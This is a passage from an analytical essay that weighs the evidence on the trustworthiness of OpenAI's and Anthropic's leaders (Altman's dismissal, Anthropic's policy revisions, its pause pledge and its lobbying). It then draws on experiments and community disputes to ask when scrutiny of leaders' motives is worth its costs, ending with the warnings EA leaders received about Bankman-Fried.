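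The directors gave the public no examples, so employees who had to choose a side within days could not check the charge. Nearly all of them threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

OpenAI then had the law firm WilmerHale review the affair, and published a summary of its conclusions in March 2024. The lawyers found that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board. They also found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." That last finding means only that the board was not obliged to dismiss him, and it could still have had good grounds to do so.

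Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, gave examples in a podcast interview that May. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also accused him of lying to other directors to push her off the board. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, said he was disappointed that she was returning to these issues and repeated the review's finding that the dismissal had not been about safety. He did not dispute the individual incidents in that reply.

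Most of Toner's examples do not depend on what Altman wanted. Board papers would show whether he told the directors about ChatGPT or the fund. Safety matters here too, even if it was not why the directors acted, because they could not protect the public from products they had not heard of. Altman recognised this in 2015, when he told Musk, in an email OpenAI has since published, that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. ChatGPT may not have met that description, but the directors could hardly have judged whether it did without knowing about it.

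Mowshowitz quotes a report that some board members thought continuing questions about the review's integrity might make another investigation necessary. Because OpenAI published only a summary of the review, outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers found Toner's examples false, or found them true but insufficient.

### Comparing Altman with Bankman-Fried

In May 2024 OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI disbanded, and the public learned of exit agreements that restrained former employees from criticising the company. In response, Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist active in EA, argued that the evidence against Altman as a "Bad Actor" was at least as strong as the evidence against Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had been before FTX collapsed. He wrote that people in EA had spent thousands of hours asking how they had missed the signs about Bankman-Fried, and that they now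 had a chance to do better.

The comparison with Bankman-Fried sets a lower bar than it seems to, because most outsiders had little evidence against him before November 2022. Missing money, which accountants could look for, decided his case, and nobody had found anything comparable at OpenAI.

Scott Alexander replied that Miller had learned too much from FTX, and that the world does not divide into bad actors, who destroy everything they touch, and everyone else. He described Altman as a cut-throat businessman with shady practices, like Bill Gates and Musk. He would not trust any of them to decide the fate of the world, but thought people could still make deals with them while keeping the risk of betrayal in mind.

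Alexander also left the question of motive open. He wrote that Altman might have a sincere vision of a good future, or want to look as though he had one, or be unable to tell the difference. Whichever was true, he advised describing Altman's good and bad qualities honestly if asked, keeping some distance, and not relying on any one strategy.

Miller's answer shows that the two men wanted to judge character for different reasons. Miller hoped to slow AI development by making the whole industry morally disreputable, and he accepted that stigma is crude and requires people to sort others into good and bad. Altman had made himself easy to stigmatise, and Miller thought critics might as well take advantage of that. Whatever its merits as a campaign, this is a poor way to find out what Altman is like, because a campaigner with this aim has no use for favourable evidence. Another participant feared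 that open hostility would lead Altman and the industry to cut ties with people concerned about safety, but Miller did not mind if that happened.

Later events have tested two participants' predictions. One thought OpenAI was only a few more such scandals from collapse and that Altman's job was at risk again. That was wrong, as he still runs the company. Another, Linch, considered Altman substantially less trustworthy than the average head of a technology company and guessed that private evidence would make him look worse as it emerged.

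Linch's guess has proved more accurate. In June 2025 two watchdog groups published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of legal documents, press reports and insider accounts that raised concerns about the company's leaders and safety culture (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, that described an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). AI Directory reports that the journalists said they had spoken with more than 100 people, and that Altman replied in a blog post.

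Sutskever and Amodei both later founded rival companies, which gives them a reason to think badly of Altman now, but they compiled the memos while they still worked for him. If two senior colleagues kept such records independently, that is better evidence than another hostile interview would be. However, reporters are more likely to obtain and publish damaging memos than reassuring ones, and the new evidence about the break with Musk favoured Altman. The reporting supports the claim that people who worked closely with Altman often felt misled, but it does not answer the question that Sutskever and Brockman asked him in 2017.

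### Samin's case against Anthropic

Amodei and his co-founders presented Anthropic as the more careful alternative to OpenAI. In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, published a long post arguing that Anthropic's leaders were untrustworthy. He addressed it mainly to the company's staff, hoping that they would demand answers or stop working on more capable AI. Some of his claims rely on sources he does not name, but many concern public documents.

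Samin's most serious charge is that Amodei privately promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities and then broke that promise. Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic early, came away from a conversation with Amodei believing this was a commitment. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones. Samin adds that another early investor had the same impression.

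Nobody disputes that Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and announced that it outperformed its competitors on most common tests. It is much less clear what Amodei had promised. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that safety research needed access to frontier models but must not speed up the release of dangerous technology. This is similar in aim to the promise that Moskovitz remembered, but it does not commit Anthropic to releasing only weaker models. Some employees have said that holding back was a strategy at the time and never a commitment.

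One forum writer, whom Samin quotes at length, listed the possible explanations. Listeners may have read too much into Amodei's words, or he may have expressed himself badly. He may have changed his mind, chosen words that reassured people without binding him, lied outright, or confused himself. The writer argued that telling most of these apart mattered little, because people mainly needed to know how far to rely on Amodei's other reassurances. The writer is right if several careful listeners misunderstood Amodei and he didn't correct them. In that case, a funder should ask for the next promise in writing, whether he lied or only communicated poorly.

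The charges about the Responsible Scaling Policy are easier to check. In this policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) according to how dangerous they could be, and sets out the safeguards that each level requires. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, explained in 2024 that Anthropic would write commitments strict enough to avoid contributing to catastrophe and then build and release models only within them. Samin found three places where the commitments had become weaker:

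| Original commitment | What changed | What Anthropic told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Manage plans and finances so that the company can afford a pause in training | Later versions left it out | Nothing, according to Samin |
| Define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below | Anthropic removed it in October 2024 | Acknowledged in the next version's list of changes |
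| Protect ASL-3 models against theft by employees | In May 2025 Anthropic exempted employees with access to systems that process the models | Changed the policy about a week before releasing its first ASL-3 model |

The successive versions of the policy support the substance of his claim. The 2023 version contains a sentence about planning for a pause that later versions lack. This alone does not make the changes a betrayal, because a company may have good reasons to revise its first attempt at a new kind of rule. Anthropic has said that applying the policy to its first product launch revealed many ambiguities. That is a reason to revise the policy openly, but it does not explain why staff and funders had to compare versions to learn what had been removed.

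Anthropic's exit agreements were similarly disputed. In July 2024 Oliver Habryka revealed that Anthropic had asked departing employees to promise not to disparage it and not to disclose that promise. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that the company was removing such terms, would not enforce them against people with safety concerns, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Habryka called the claim that they had been unclear a lie. The researcher Neel Nanda then confirmed that his own agreement had explicitly barred him from mentioning it. Nanda's account shows that McCandlish's description did not fit at least one agreement, but McCandlish lied only if he knew that, and nothing Samin quotes shows whether he did.

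### Lobbying and the company's purpose

Samin also compares what Anthropic's leaders have said about regulation with what they have done. In July 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that the law should require tests and audits of AI models during training. A year later Anthropic asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes instead of suing them over poor precautions before any harm occurred. In 2025 Amodei wrote that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency.

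By Samin's count, legislators fully met five of Anthropic's requests on SB 1047, partly met three and rejected one. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally support it. Samin concludes that the company had tried to kill the bill while letting its staff think it was in favour. An Anthropic employee replied that the company had not tried to kill the bill, and that it had proposed a weaker approach because the original could not have become law. The governor vetoed even the amended version, which is some evidence for the employee's argument but does not explain why Anthropic withheld formal support after getting most of what it wanted.

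In another case, Samin accuses a co-founder, Jack Clark, of lying. Clark warned that New York's RAISE Act, another AI safety bill, could expose "smaller companies" to fines of millions of dollars for minor violations. Samin points out that the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on computing power, and that Clark must have known this. Clark's warning was misleading about who was at risk. But a defender could say that a developer spending $100 million is still small beside Google, so here too his words alone don't prove that he lied.

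Samin goes furthest in questioning why Anthropic exists. The company describes its mission as ensuring that transformative AI helps people flourish, but its certificate of incorporation gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Samin takes the certificate's wording as evidence that building AI was always the real aim, and doubts that such a purpose is compatible with stopping development. He adds that Amodei had pushed to scale language models rapidly at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it attract money and staff.

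The wording of a certificate of incorporation is poor evidence of the founders' motives. Lawyers draft purpose clauses broadly, and founders who sincerely believed that safety research needed frontier models would also have listed developing AI as a purpose. The benefits of a good reputation are no better evidence, since an honest company would enjoy them too.

Samin has a better argument. If Anthropic's leaders were simply learning more about a difficult subject, he writes, they should sometimes become more cautious and sometimes less, but they keep becoming less cautious. Suppose that the company had revised six commitments and loosened all six. If honest leaders were equally likely to tighten or loosen each one, this would happen only once in 64 times. If self-interested leaders had a 95 per cent chance of loosening each one, it would happen 74 per cent of the time, which is 47 times as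 often.

But honest leaders also face pressure from competitors to loosen their commitments. If it led them to loosen 80 per cent of the commitments they revised, they would loosen six out of six 26 per cent of the time, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 47 to less than 3. The argument also requires a full list of the commitments that Anthropic kept, tightened or loosened, whereas Samin was collecting examples of broken trust.

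### What readers made of the charges

Ngo replied that the post contained real evidence of shady conduct, but was written more to lower trust in Anthropic than to work out what was going on there. He wanted critics to name a standard of behaviour and compare the company with it. He could learn very little from the word "untrustworthy" without knowing whether Samin was comparing Anthropic with other AI companies, companies in general or some ideal. He also wanted to know how much of the gap between words and deeds was due to deception, and how much to leaders sometimes having to change their minds.

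Samin claimed that Anthropic was now about as focused on selling products as OpenAI. Ngo answered that the two companies might differ greatly in how they divided their staff, computing power and executives' time between products and research, and that he could not tell whether Samin knew. An outsider could test the claim with figures on how each company divided these resources, but not with an impression of what its leaders cared about.

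Samin replied that a complicated organisation can still be untrustworthy as a whole. He is right, but many of his individual findings are more useful than his headline. For example, an employee who reads that a sentence disappeared from the policy can ask a manager why.

While explaining a different dispute with Samin, Ngo had disclosed that about two thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. He also speculated that Samin's Russian background might incline him to assume bad faith in people with power. Samin objected that this attacked his origins and had nothing to do with the facts, and Ngo said he considered the point less relevant than the rest. Ngo's speculation made the mistake that Lewis described in *Bulverism*, since Samin's origins could not change what Anthropic had removed from its policy. Another participant complained about the amateur psychoanalysis and warned that a decision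 about working with strangers is "doomed to fail" if it relies on guessing their inner lives.

The Anthropic employee made a different defence, saying that he had much private information pointing the other way, that some of Samin's material came from people he knew had lied about the company, and that he kept a written list of things that would make him resign. A reader asked whether his not resigning meant that, as far as he knew, the leaders had never lied about anything substantial. The list may well help him discipline his own judgement, but outsiders can't learn much from his staying without knowing what is on it.

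Several people thought that the disagreement was more about how dangerous AI is than about honesty. People who think catastrophe unlikely may be glad that a comparatively careful company is among the leaders, while those who think it likely will object to any company that makes AI more capable, however candid its founders. One commenter thought that Anthropic was probably right to advance the state of the art, but that its leaders had been either dishonest about doing so or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour. He worried more that they were less afraid of misaligned AI than he was, and would therefore carry on despite ambiguous warning signs.

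Samin touches on the same difference. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as though alignment might be extremely hard unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would have no way to control the technology. He was now asking for evidence that alignment was unmanageable, although the 2023 rule had required evidence that it was manageable. An honest optimist could make that shift without noticing, and it could do as much damage as a lie.

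### The pause pledge and the call to slow down

Anthropic made its largest change publicly. On 24 February 2026, it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its reason was that a company that stops alone lets its rivals overtake it, which makes nobody safer if those rivals are less careful.

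Three months earlier, Samin had asked Anthropic's staff whether its leaders would keep their promises if that meant falling behind in the race, and whether they would draw attention to any promises they dropped. The leaders did not keep the promise to pause. But they published a complete rewrite, and the press reported the change at once, so the company was more candid in 2026 than it had been about some of its earlier revisions.

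The reasoning may be sound, but it would have been just as sound in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. A pledge to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing would set the company back, and pausing will almost always set back a leading AI company with rivals close behind. People who joined or funded Anthropic because of the pledge therefore lost most of what they had relied on, whatever the leaders' reasons were.

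On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it moves, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators without waiting for other companies to do the same. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

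This weakens one of Samin's charges. He had written that Anthropic's leaders told the safety community that a global slowdown would be good but would not say so loudly in public, and Amodei has now said something close to it. The essay is also consistent with the February rewrite, because a leader who believed that pausing alone was useless and that a joint slowdown was necessary would drop the company's pledge to pause alone and call for a joint slowdown.

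A self-interested leader could do the same. A general slowdown would suit a company near the front, and calling for one requires little of the company until others agree. The commitment to admit evaluators is more informative because Anthropic can carry it out alone and will bear the burden. Its value as evidence depends on details that outsiders can check later, such as whether the evaluators see unreleased models, whether they can publish their findings, and whether Anthropic keeps them after an embarrassing report.

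### Which findings needed a judgement of motive

Critics of both companies often wrote as though they were exposing what leaders wanted. Most of the points they established did not require it.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | Does the answer require a judgement of motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Would Musk's terms have given one person control of OpenAI? | The terms he asked for | No |
| Did hope of profit affect how Brockman and Sutskever negotiated? | Their own admission | Yes |
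| Did Brockman deceive Musk? | What he told Musk, compared with his journal | Yes, since it depends on what he intended |
| Did Altman keep important facts from the board? | Board papers and directors' testimony | No |
| Is AGI Altman's main motivation? | Colleagues' impressions | Yes |
| Did Anthropic weaken its policy without saying so? | Successive versions and announcements | No |
| Did Amodei deliberately mislead early investors? | Listeners' memories | Yes |
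| Did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause? | The 2026 policy | No |
| Is Amodei's call to slow down sincere? | What Anthropic does next | Yes |

Documents have answered, or could answer, the questions that required no judgement of motive. Most of the questions that did require one are still open, even after a lawsuit forced OpenAI's founders to hand over their private papers. The exception is how money affected Brockman and Sutskever, which outsiders know about because the two men noticed the effect and wrote it down.

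Comparing a company's words with its deeds is enough to decide whether to rely on its next promise. An employee at Anthropic can see that the company has revised burdensome commitments and should expect it to do so again, whether its leaders are cynical or sincere. The comparison helps less in predicting what a leader would do in a situation that no promise covers, such as the first weeks after a company builds an AI far more powerful than any rival's. Sutskever and Brockman had that situation in mind in 2017 when they objected to giving Musk the power to decide, because they could not be sure what he would want by then.

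## Whether suspicion discourages altruism

Questioning people's motives can do harm. Hours after Sutskever and Brockman questioned Musk's wish for control, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI, although he may have been angrier about losing the negotiation than about being questioned.

The writer who said that EA doesn't need people with pristine motives predicted that less good will get done if altruists shame one another for wanting friends or status. This will happen only if people feel scrutiny as distrust and respond by working less hard or leaving. Those who leave also have to be mostly sincere, since a community that drives out its frauds is better off. Any of these conditions could fail. For example, a treasurer may dislike the annual audit and still do her job well.

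### What control does to effort

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) is a well-known test of whether distrust lowers effort. In its game, one player, the agent, had 120 points and chose how many to give to another, the principal, who received two points for each point given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum gift, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game.

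An agent who cared only about money would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if the principal imposed one, so a principal facing such agents should always impose it. But most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. When the minimum was 5 points, they gave about 12 on average if it was imposed and about 25 if they were left free. With a minimum of 10, the averages were about 17 and 23, and with a minimum of 20 they were almost equal. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

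The rules of the game also determine who can react badly to a minimum. A selfish agent, who would otherwise give nothing, gives more. Only generous agents, who would have given more than the minimum, can give less in protest. The loss in this game therefore comes from the people whom critics of scrutiny want to protect.

The size of the loss is much less certain. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and two co-authors repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 points four times, with 476 students in all. Their results largely conflicted with those of the original study. Agents did resent control, but usually not enough to cancel out what principals gained by imposing it.

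Even in the original experiment, the weakest control did the most damage. A required minimum of 5 points offended generous agents and extracted very little from selfish ones, whereas a minimum of 20 extracted enough to make up for the offence. If scrutiny of leaders works similarly, public suspicion that can't constrain them may do the most damage, because it insults sincere leaders while dishonest ones can ignore it.

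### How observers judge mixed motives

Suspicion could also discourage altruists by taking away the respect they hoped to earn. Dan Pallotta's company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years, and he earned nearly $400,000 a year. When the public learned of his pay, there was an outcry and the company collapsed. By his account, donations from one annual fundraiser then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

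*Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) tested whether people judge self-interested good deeds more harshly than plain self-interest. In the first experiment, a man volunteered at a woman's workplace for several hours a week to win her affection. Some participants read that she worked at a homeless shelter and others that she worked at a coffee shop. On a scale from 1 to 9, the shelter group rated his morality at 4.75 and the coffee shop group rated it at 5.62. A third group read both stories and rated him about equally in each.

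The effect extended to hypothetical decisions about money. Participants chose between a promoter who charged a small flat fee and one who raised more money but kept 5 per cent as profit. Those who imagined running a charity were willing to give up about $173,000 of its income to avoid the profit-making promoter, compared with about $59,000 for those who imagined running a corporation.

Newman and Cain think people compare a self-interested altruist with someone who would have done the same good without personal gain, but do not compare a plainly selfish person with anybody. In another experiment that supports this, participants read about a business owner who wanted to attract customers. They thought worse of him if he gave millions to charity than if he spent the money on advertising. A reminder that he could have chosen the other option reversed the ratings. Newman says in the Association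 for Psychological Science's *When Charitable Acts Are ‘Tainted’ by Personal Gain* that the effect "can be framed away".

A similar bias may affect how people judge AI companies. Critics may compare Anthropic, which claims to put safety first, with an imaginary company that never compromises, but make no such comparison for a rival that promised less. Leaders would then learn to promise less. Critics can guard against this by naming a real alternative to compare the company with, much as Ngo did when he asked what standard Samin was holding Anthropic to.

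### Hidden and admitted self-interest

Six more recent experiments, with 4,732 participants in total, suggest that people mostly object to pretence. Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, argues that people reserve praise, trust and status for those who sacrifice something to help others. Someone who seems to claim these rewards without making the sacrifice looks like a cheat.

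Hafenbrädl repeated the story of the shelter and the coffee shop and found much the same difference, with ratings of 4.63 for the shelter and 5.33 for the coffee shop. In a new version, the man told the woman before he started that he was only there because he wanted to date her. The ratings were 5.07 and 5.09, so the penalty for helping at the shelter disappeared.

Another of his stories is closer to the founding of an AI company. The owner of a small drug company asks rich investors for loans. She plans to make a profit of $7 million and to give the drug away in poor countries. Participants rated her morality at 6.32 if she stressed the free drugs and kept quiet about the profit, 7.99 if she told the investors about both, and 7.45 if she had no charitable plan.

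Finally, Hafenbrädl tested trust with real money. Senders had 30 cents and could pass some of it to a receiver. The experimenter tripled whatever they sent, and the receiver decided how much to return. Some receivers had donated a bonus to charity only after the experimenter offered them a larger bonus for doing so. If they announced the donation without mentioning the second bonus, senders gave them 5.6 cents less than they would have given a stranger. If they admitted it, senders gave 2.6 cents less. Receivers who had refused to donate got 4.6 cents less. The experiment therefore confirms that openness helps, but the difference between 5.6 and 4.6 cents is too small to show that tainted altruism is worse than none.

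These results give less reason to fear that any mention of mixed motives will shame altruists. An alignment researcher who says that she enjoys the prestige and expects to become rich will probably lose less respect than one who hides this until a journalist finds out. The results also suggest a mild form of scrutiny, in which leaders are asked to publish their shareholdings and other interests before anyone accuses them of anything.

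But openness can't satisfy an observer who reinterprets every good deed. *No Good Deed Goes Unquestioned* (Critcher and Dunning, 2011) reports four studies of how people keep believing in the power of self-interest. When participants learned that selfless behaviour was common, they saw more self-interest in it. Critcher and Dunning also used Bayes' rule to calculate how much self-interest participants should see in an act, given their prior beliefs. Participants saw more than that in apparently selfless acts, but about the right amount in apparently selfish ones. A community that thinks this way would explain away even a leader's major sacrifices, and she would have little reason to make them.

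Suspicion is attractive partly because it looks useful. *Cynical, But Useful?* reports that lay people expected cynical leaders to be better than trusting ones at detecting and preventing employee misconduct, but this doesn't show that cynical leaders are better at it. Cynical people also tend to treat others with disrespect and receive it in return, which can reinforce their low opinion of human nature.

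People may also resent altruists because they expect altruists to judge them. The psychologists Julia Minson and Benoît Monin asked meat eaters to write down words they associated with vegetarians, and 47 per cent wrote something negative. The more participants expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative their words were. In a second study, participants rated vegetarians less favourably if they had first imagined what vegetarians thought of meat eaters. An AI safety campaigner may therefore attract suspicion, whatever her motives, because other people take her choices as criticism of their own.

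### Whether this applies to leaders

These studies of mixed motives measured how observers react. None of the results described here shows an altruist giving up because of what observers thought, so the last step of the argument, that suspicion discourages altruists, rests on cases like Pallotta's.

Kosfeld and Falk's agents did change their behaviour, but they had less at stake than the head of an AI company. By being less generous, they could lose only the principal's gratitude, which they would never receive in person. A chief executive who works less hard may lose her power, her fortune and her place in history. Scrutiny also doesn't drive every leader away. Altman still runs OpenAI after a dismissal and a hostile trial, though he is only one example and is unusually resilient.

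It also matters who benefits from the effort. In the game, an agent's gift always helped the principal, so any reduction in giving was a loss. If suspicion makes the head of an AI company slower to train a more powerful model, the public may benefit. Much of the good a sincere leader does is restraint, which the game doesn't measure.

Not every check expresses distrust. The principal in the experiment chose to restrict one particular agent, whereas a bank that requires two signatures on every large payment doesn't imply that any particular manager looks dishonest. Similarly, the leaders of AI companies have less reason to take offence if every company has to admit outside evaluators than if a forum demands them from one person whom its members dislike.

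The experiments are more informative about volunteers and junior researchers, who often earn less than they could elsewhere, can leave easily, and depend on the respect of their peers. Suspicion may discourage them even when it is directed at somebody else. A student who reads hundreds of comments about whether a famous researcher secretly wants power may decide to work in a less contentious field. Nobody can count such people, because they never join. The public quarrels over Conjecture and other small organisations show only the reactions of those who stayed long enough to write about them.

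### The dispute over moral condemnation

Some critics want to go beyond questioning motives and condemn the people involved. In a 2025 forum discussion, Geoffrey Miller, who had earlier compared Altman with Bankman-Fried, pleaded for the courage to stigmatise people who lead, fund, lobby for or work in the AGI industry. He included those who do safety work at AI companies.

Miller argued that people direct moral judgements at other people, and seldom at abstractions such as competition between companies. He thought that if campaigners say an industry may kill everyone's children but stay friendly with its staff, the public will conclude that they don't believe it. He blamed campaigners' reluctance to condemn AI developers on friendship and shared tastes, since many of them know developers as neighbours or old classmates. He wanted developers to feel intense shame and then be able to redeem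 themselves by leaving and telling the public what they had seen.

One participant agreed that the conflict was moral as well as technical but wanted critics to condemn the work rather than the people doing it. Calling a person evil, he argued, makes it harder for that person to change gradually and for the two groups to negotiate. Miller replied that safety advocates had kept up respectful conversations with developers for a decade and that it had not worked. He added that the companies' high pay led people to ignore their own doubts. Another participant, who had protested outside AI companies, supported stigmatising the work but feared being wrong about a person. In his view, someone who wrongly calls another person evil owes them much more than an apology.

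An alignment researcher at OpenAI wrote that he was one of the people Miller hoped to deter, and that he doubted the attempt would work. Someone in the discussion had brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. The researcher, who had lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust, found such comparisons abhorrent. He said he was still willing to talk to people with different opinions, but did not look forward to dealing with anyone who made such comparisons. Another participant replied that if the dangers were as great as he himself believed, staff at AI companies were doing enormous harm. He added that he respected those who accepted how much was at stake if they made mistakes.

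Miller's plan and the case against scrutiny both depend on the prediction that moral disapproval makes people leave. Miller thinks that would be good, and opponents of scrutiny think it would be bad. The OpenAI researcher's reaction suggests that people may instead keep their jobs and stop listening to their critics. Minson and Monin's results also suggest this, since participants thought worse of people they expected to condemn them.

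If stigma does make people leave, the most conscientious may go first. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 20 worry seriously about catastrophe. If condemnation persuades 10 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80 to resign, the share of researchers who are worried falls from 20 to 12 per cent. Miller could reply that the 20 were achieving nothing and that their presence made the company look respectable. The company's decisions are better evidence of how much influence the 20 had than their feelings are.

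### Barnett and the word "traitor"

In 2025 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who had worked at the AI forecasting organisation Epoch, complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that a prominent member of EA had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding Mechanize, an AI start-up. Others in the discussion identified her as Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Barnett said he still held most of EA's principles but disagreed about whether to slow AI down. He warned that a community that tolerates such attacks discourages honest discussion.

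One critic said the charge against Barnett was about money, because he had worked on grants from people who wanted to make AI safer and was allegedly now using the results to speed AI up. Barnett denied this, saying that the start-up had separate funding and did not plan to make meaningful use of data or tools from his earlier work. Chris Leong, another participant, thought the word "meaningful" left the denial unclear. But he also disputed the critic's description of what the funders wanted, and the critic corrected it.

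Leong would not call Barnett a traitor, because the word turns one action into a permanent trait. But he was willing to call the founding of Mechanize "a betrayal of sorts", since it would make it harder for funders to support forecasters with a range of opinions without also helping to speed up AI. Another participant thought Barnett could hardly have betrayed a cause he had never joined, pointing out that he had argued publicly against slowing AI for at least two and a half years.

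Grant agreements and a list of what the start-up uses could settle the more precise charge, while the word "traitor" mainly led to an argument about loyalty. Barnett's complaint shows that the accusation hurt him and changed how he saw the community. The accusation did not stop him from founding the company or calling himself an effective altruist.

Leong told Barnett that many people, including himself, had been too ready to believe OpenAI and Bankman-Fried, and that it must be unpleasant to be distrusted because of what others had done. If he is right, some of the suspicion that discourages sincere people arose because people had failed to question those who were insincere.

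### What silence costs

People who think their colleagues are doing harm can also become discouraged when nobody mentions it. In an earlier discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member asked why they kept meeting people at EA events who made AI more capable or sold it, when they had thought the community considered this one of the worst things a person could do. When the member raised the ethics of the work with one such person, that person shrugged. The member felt that people were expected to be so charitable that "I can't even begin to have these conversations", and feared they were going insane.

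Others answered that shunning these people would be a huge mistake. They argued that less careful staff would replace them, that some were learning skills they would later use for safety, and that the safety community was too small to frighten a much larger industry. The member replied that few people seemed to move on to safety work as planned. The member also thought that EA's approval mattered a great deal to people inside it, even if it mattered little to the industry.

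Four years later, one of their opponents wrote that the member had been significantly closer to the truth. But he thought they had both missed a better question, whether anyone could clearly separate research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable. A community that can't separate them can't know whom to shun. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped develop for safety and OpenAI used in ChatGPT, counts as both.

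This member's account of distress, like Barnett's complaint, is personal testimony from someone with a stake in the outcome. It is enough to show that silence also does some harm. The discussion produced two alternatives to shunning people or excusing them. One participant resolved to tell AI developers that their work was very harmful while staying cordial. Another suggested giving people credit only for specific commitments made in advance. This participant belonged to a cryptocurrency investment group whose members had promised to give away everything they earned from it beyond $2 million after tax.

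### When scrutiny is worth the cost

A simple calculation shows how the gains and losses fit together. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that self-interest has bent a leader's decision, and that scrutiny has a 10 per cent chance of correcting a bent decision. Scrutiny costs 5 units of time and effort, and discourages people who would have done 10 units of good. If a bent decision does harm H, then:

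net gain = 0.20 × 0.10 × H − 5 − 10

| Harm from a bent decision | Expected gain from scrutiny | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 15 | −13 |
| 750 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 15 | +5 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 15 | +185 |

On these invented figures, examining a leader's motives is easily worth the effort and lost goodwill if the leader decides whether to release a very dangerous model, but not if they run a small reading group.

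The calculation leaves out the harm of correcting a sound decision, and in this example four out of five of the leader's decisions are sound. If scrutiny frightens her into abandoning 1 per cent of those, and each was worth 1,000 units, the expected loss is 8 units and the net gain of 5 becomes a loss of 3.

The calculation also leaves out deterrence. If leaders who expect scrutiny make bent decisions 18 per cent of the time instead of 20, and each bent decision does 1,000 units of harm, deterrence prevents an average of 20 units of harm per decision. That is more than scrutiny gains by correcting decisions. But if there is an even chance that a rival would do the same harm anyway, correcting one leader achieves only half as much.

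The loss of contributors could also differ from 10 units. Asking every leader for a list of financial interests might discourage people worth only 2 units. Scrutiny would then produce a net gain of 13 units when the harm is 1,000, but still a net loss of 5 when the harm is 100. If silence would have driven away people worth 4 units, the loss caused by speaking is 4 units smaller. And if some of those who leave were doing harm, their departure counts as a benefit of scrutiny.

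The experiments can't supply these numbers, because a few cents withheld in a trust game can't tell us how many researchers would change careers. Doubling the loss of contributors to 20 units turns the gain into a loss when the harm is 1,000, but when the harm is 10,000, that loss would have to reach 195 before scrutiny stopped being worthwhile.

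## Three episodes of scrutiny inside the communities

Members of these communities have tried to scrutinise powerful people themselves, and three of their attempts show the drawbacks and benefits better than invented numbers can. From 2018, former colleagues of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, privately warned EA leaders about him. In June 2023 two anonymous writers published a critique of the alignment start-up Conjecture. Three months later a member of the team that runs LessWrong published an investigation of Nonlinear, a small organisation that supported AI safety projects. None of these critics could compel anyone to hand over documents or answer questions.

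### What EA leaders heard about Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried traded cryptocurrency and did not lead an alignment organisation. He promised to give nearly all his wealth away, and effective altruists considered him one of their own. When Bankman-Fried was a student, MacAskill had persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and donate his earnings. In 2017 Bankman-Fried started a trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Donors from the movement provided its first funding, and most of its early staff were effective altruists too.

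In April 2018 four Alameda executives asked Sam Bankman-Fried to resign as chief executive and offered to buy him out. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) quotes the document they prepared for the meeting, in which they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They also wrote, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He refused, so the four left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

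Around this time, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who later ran FTX's charitable fund. According to TIME, at least three people spoke to MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. Those who raised concerns said that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had broken a promise about who would own the firm, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Nobody reported a specific crime. Prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019, and the former employees say they could not have foreseen anything on that scale.

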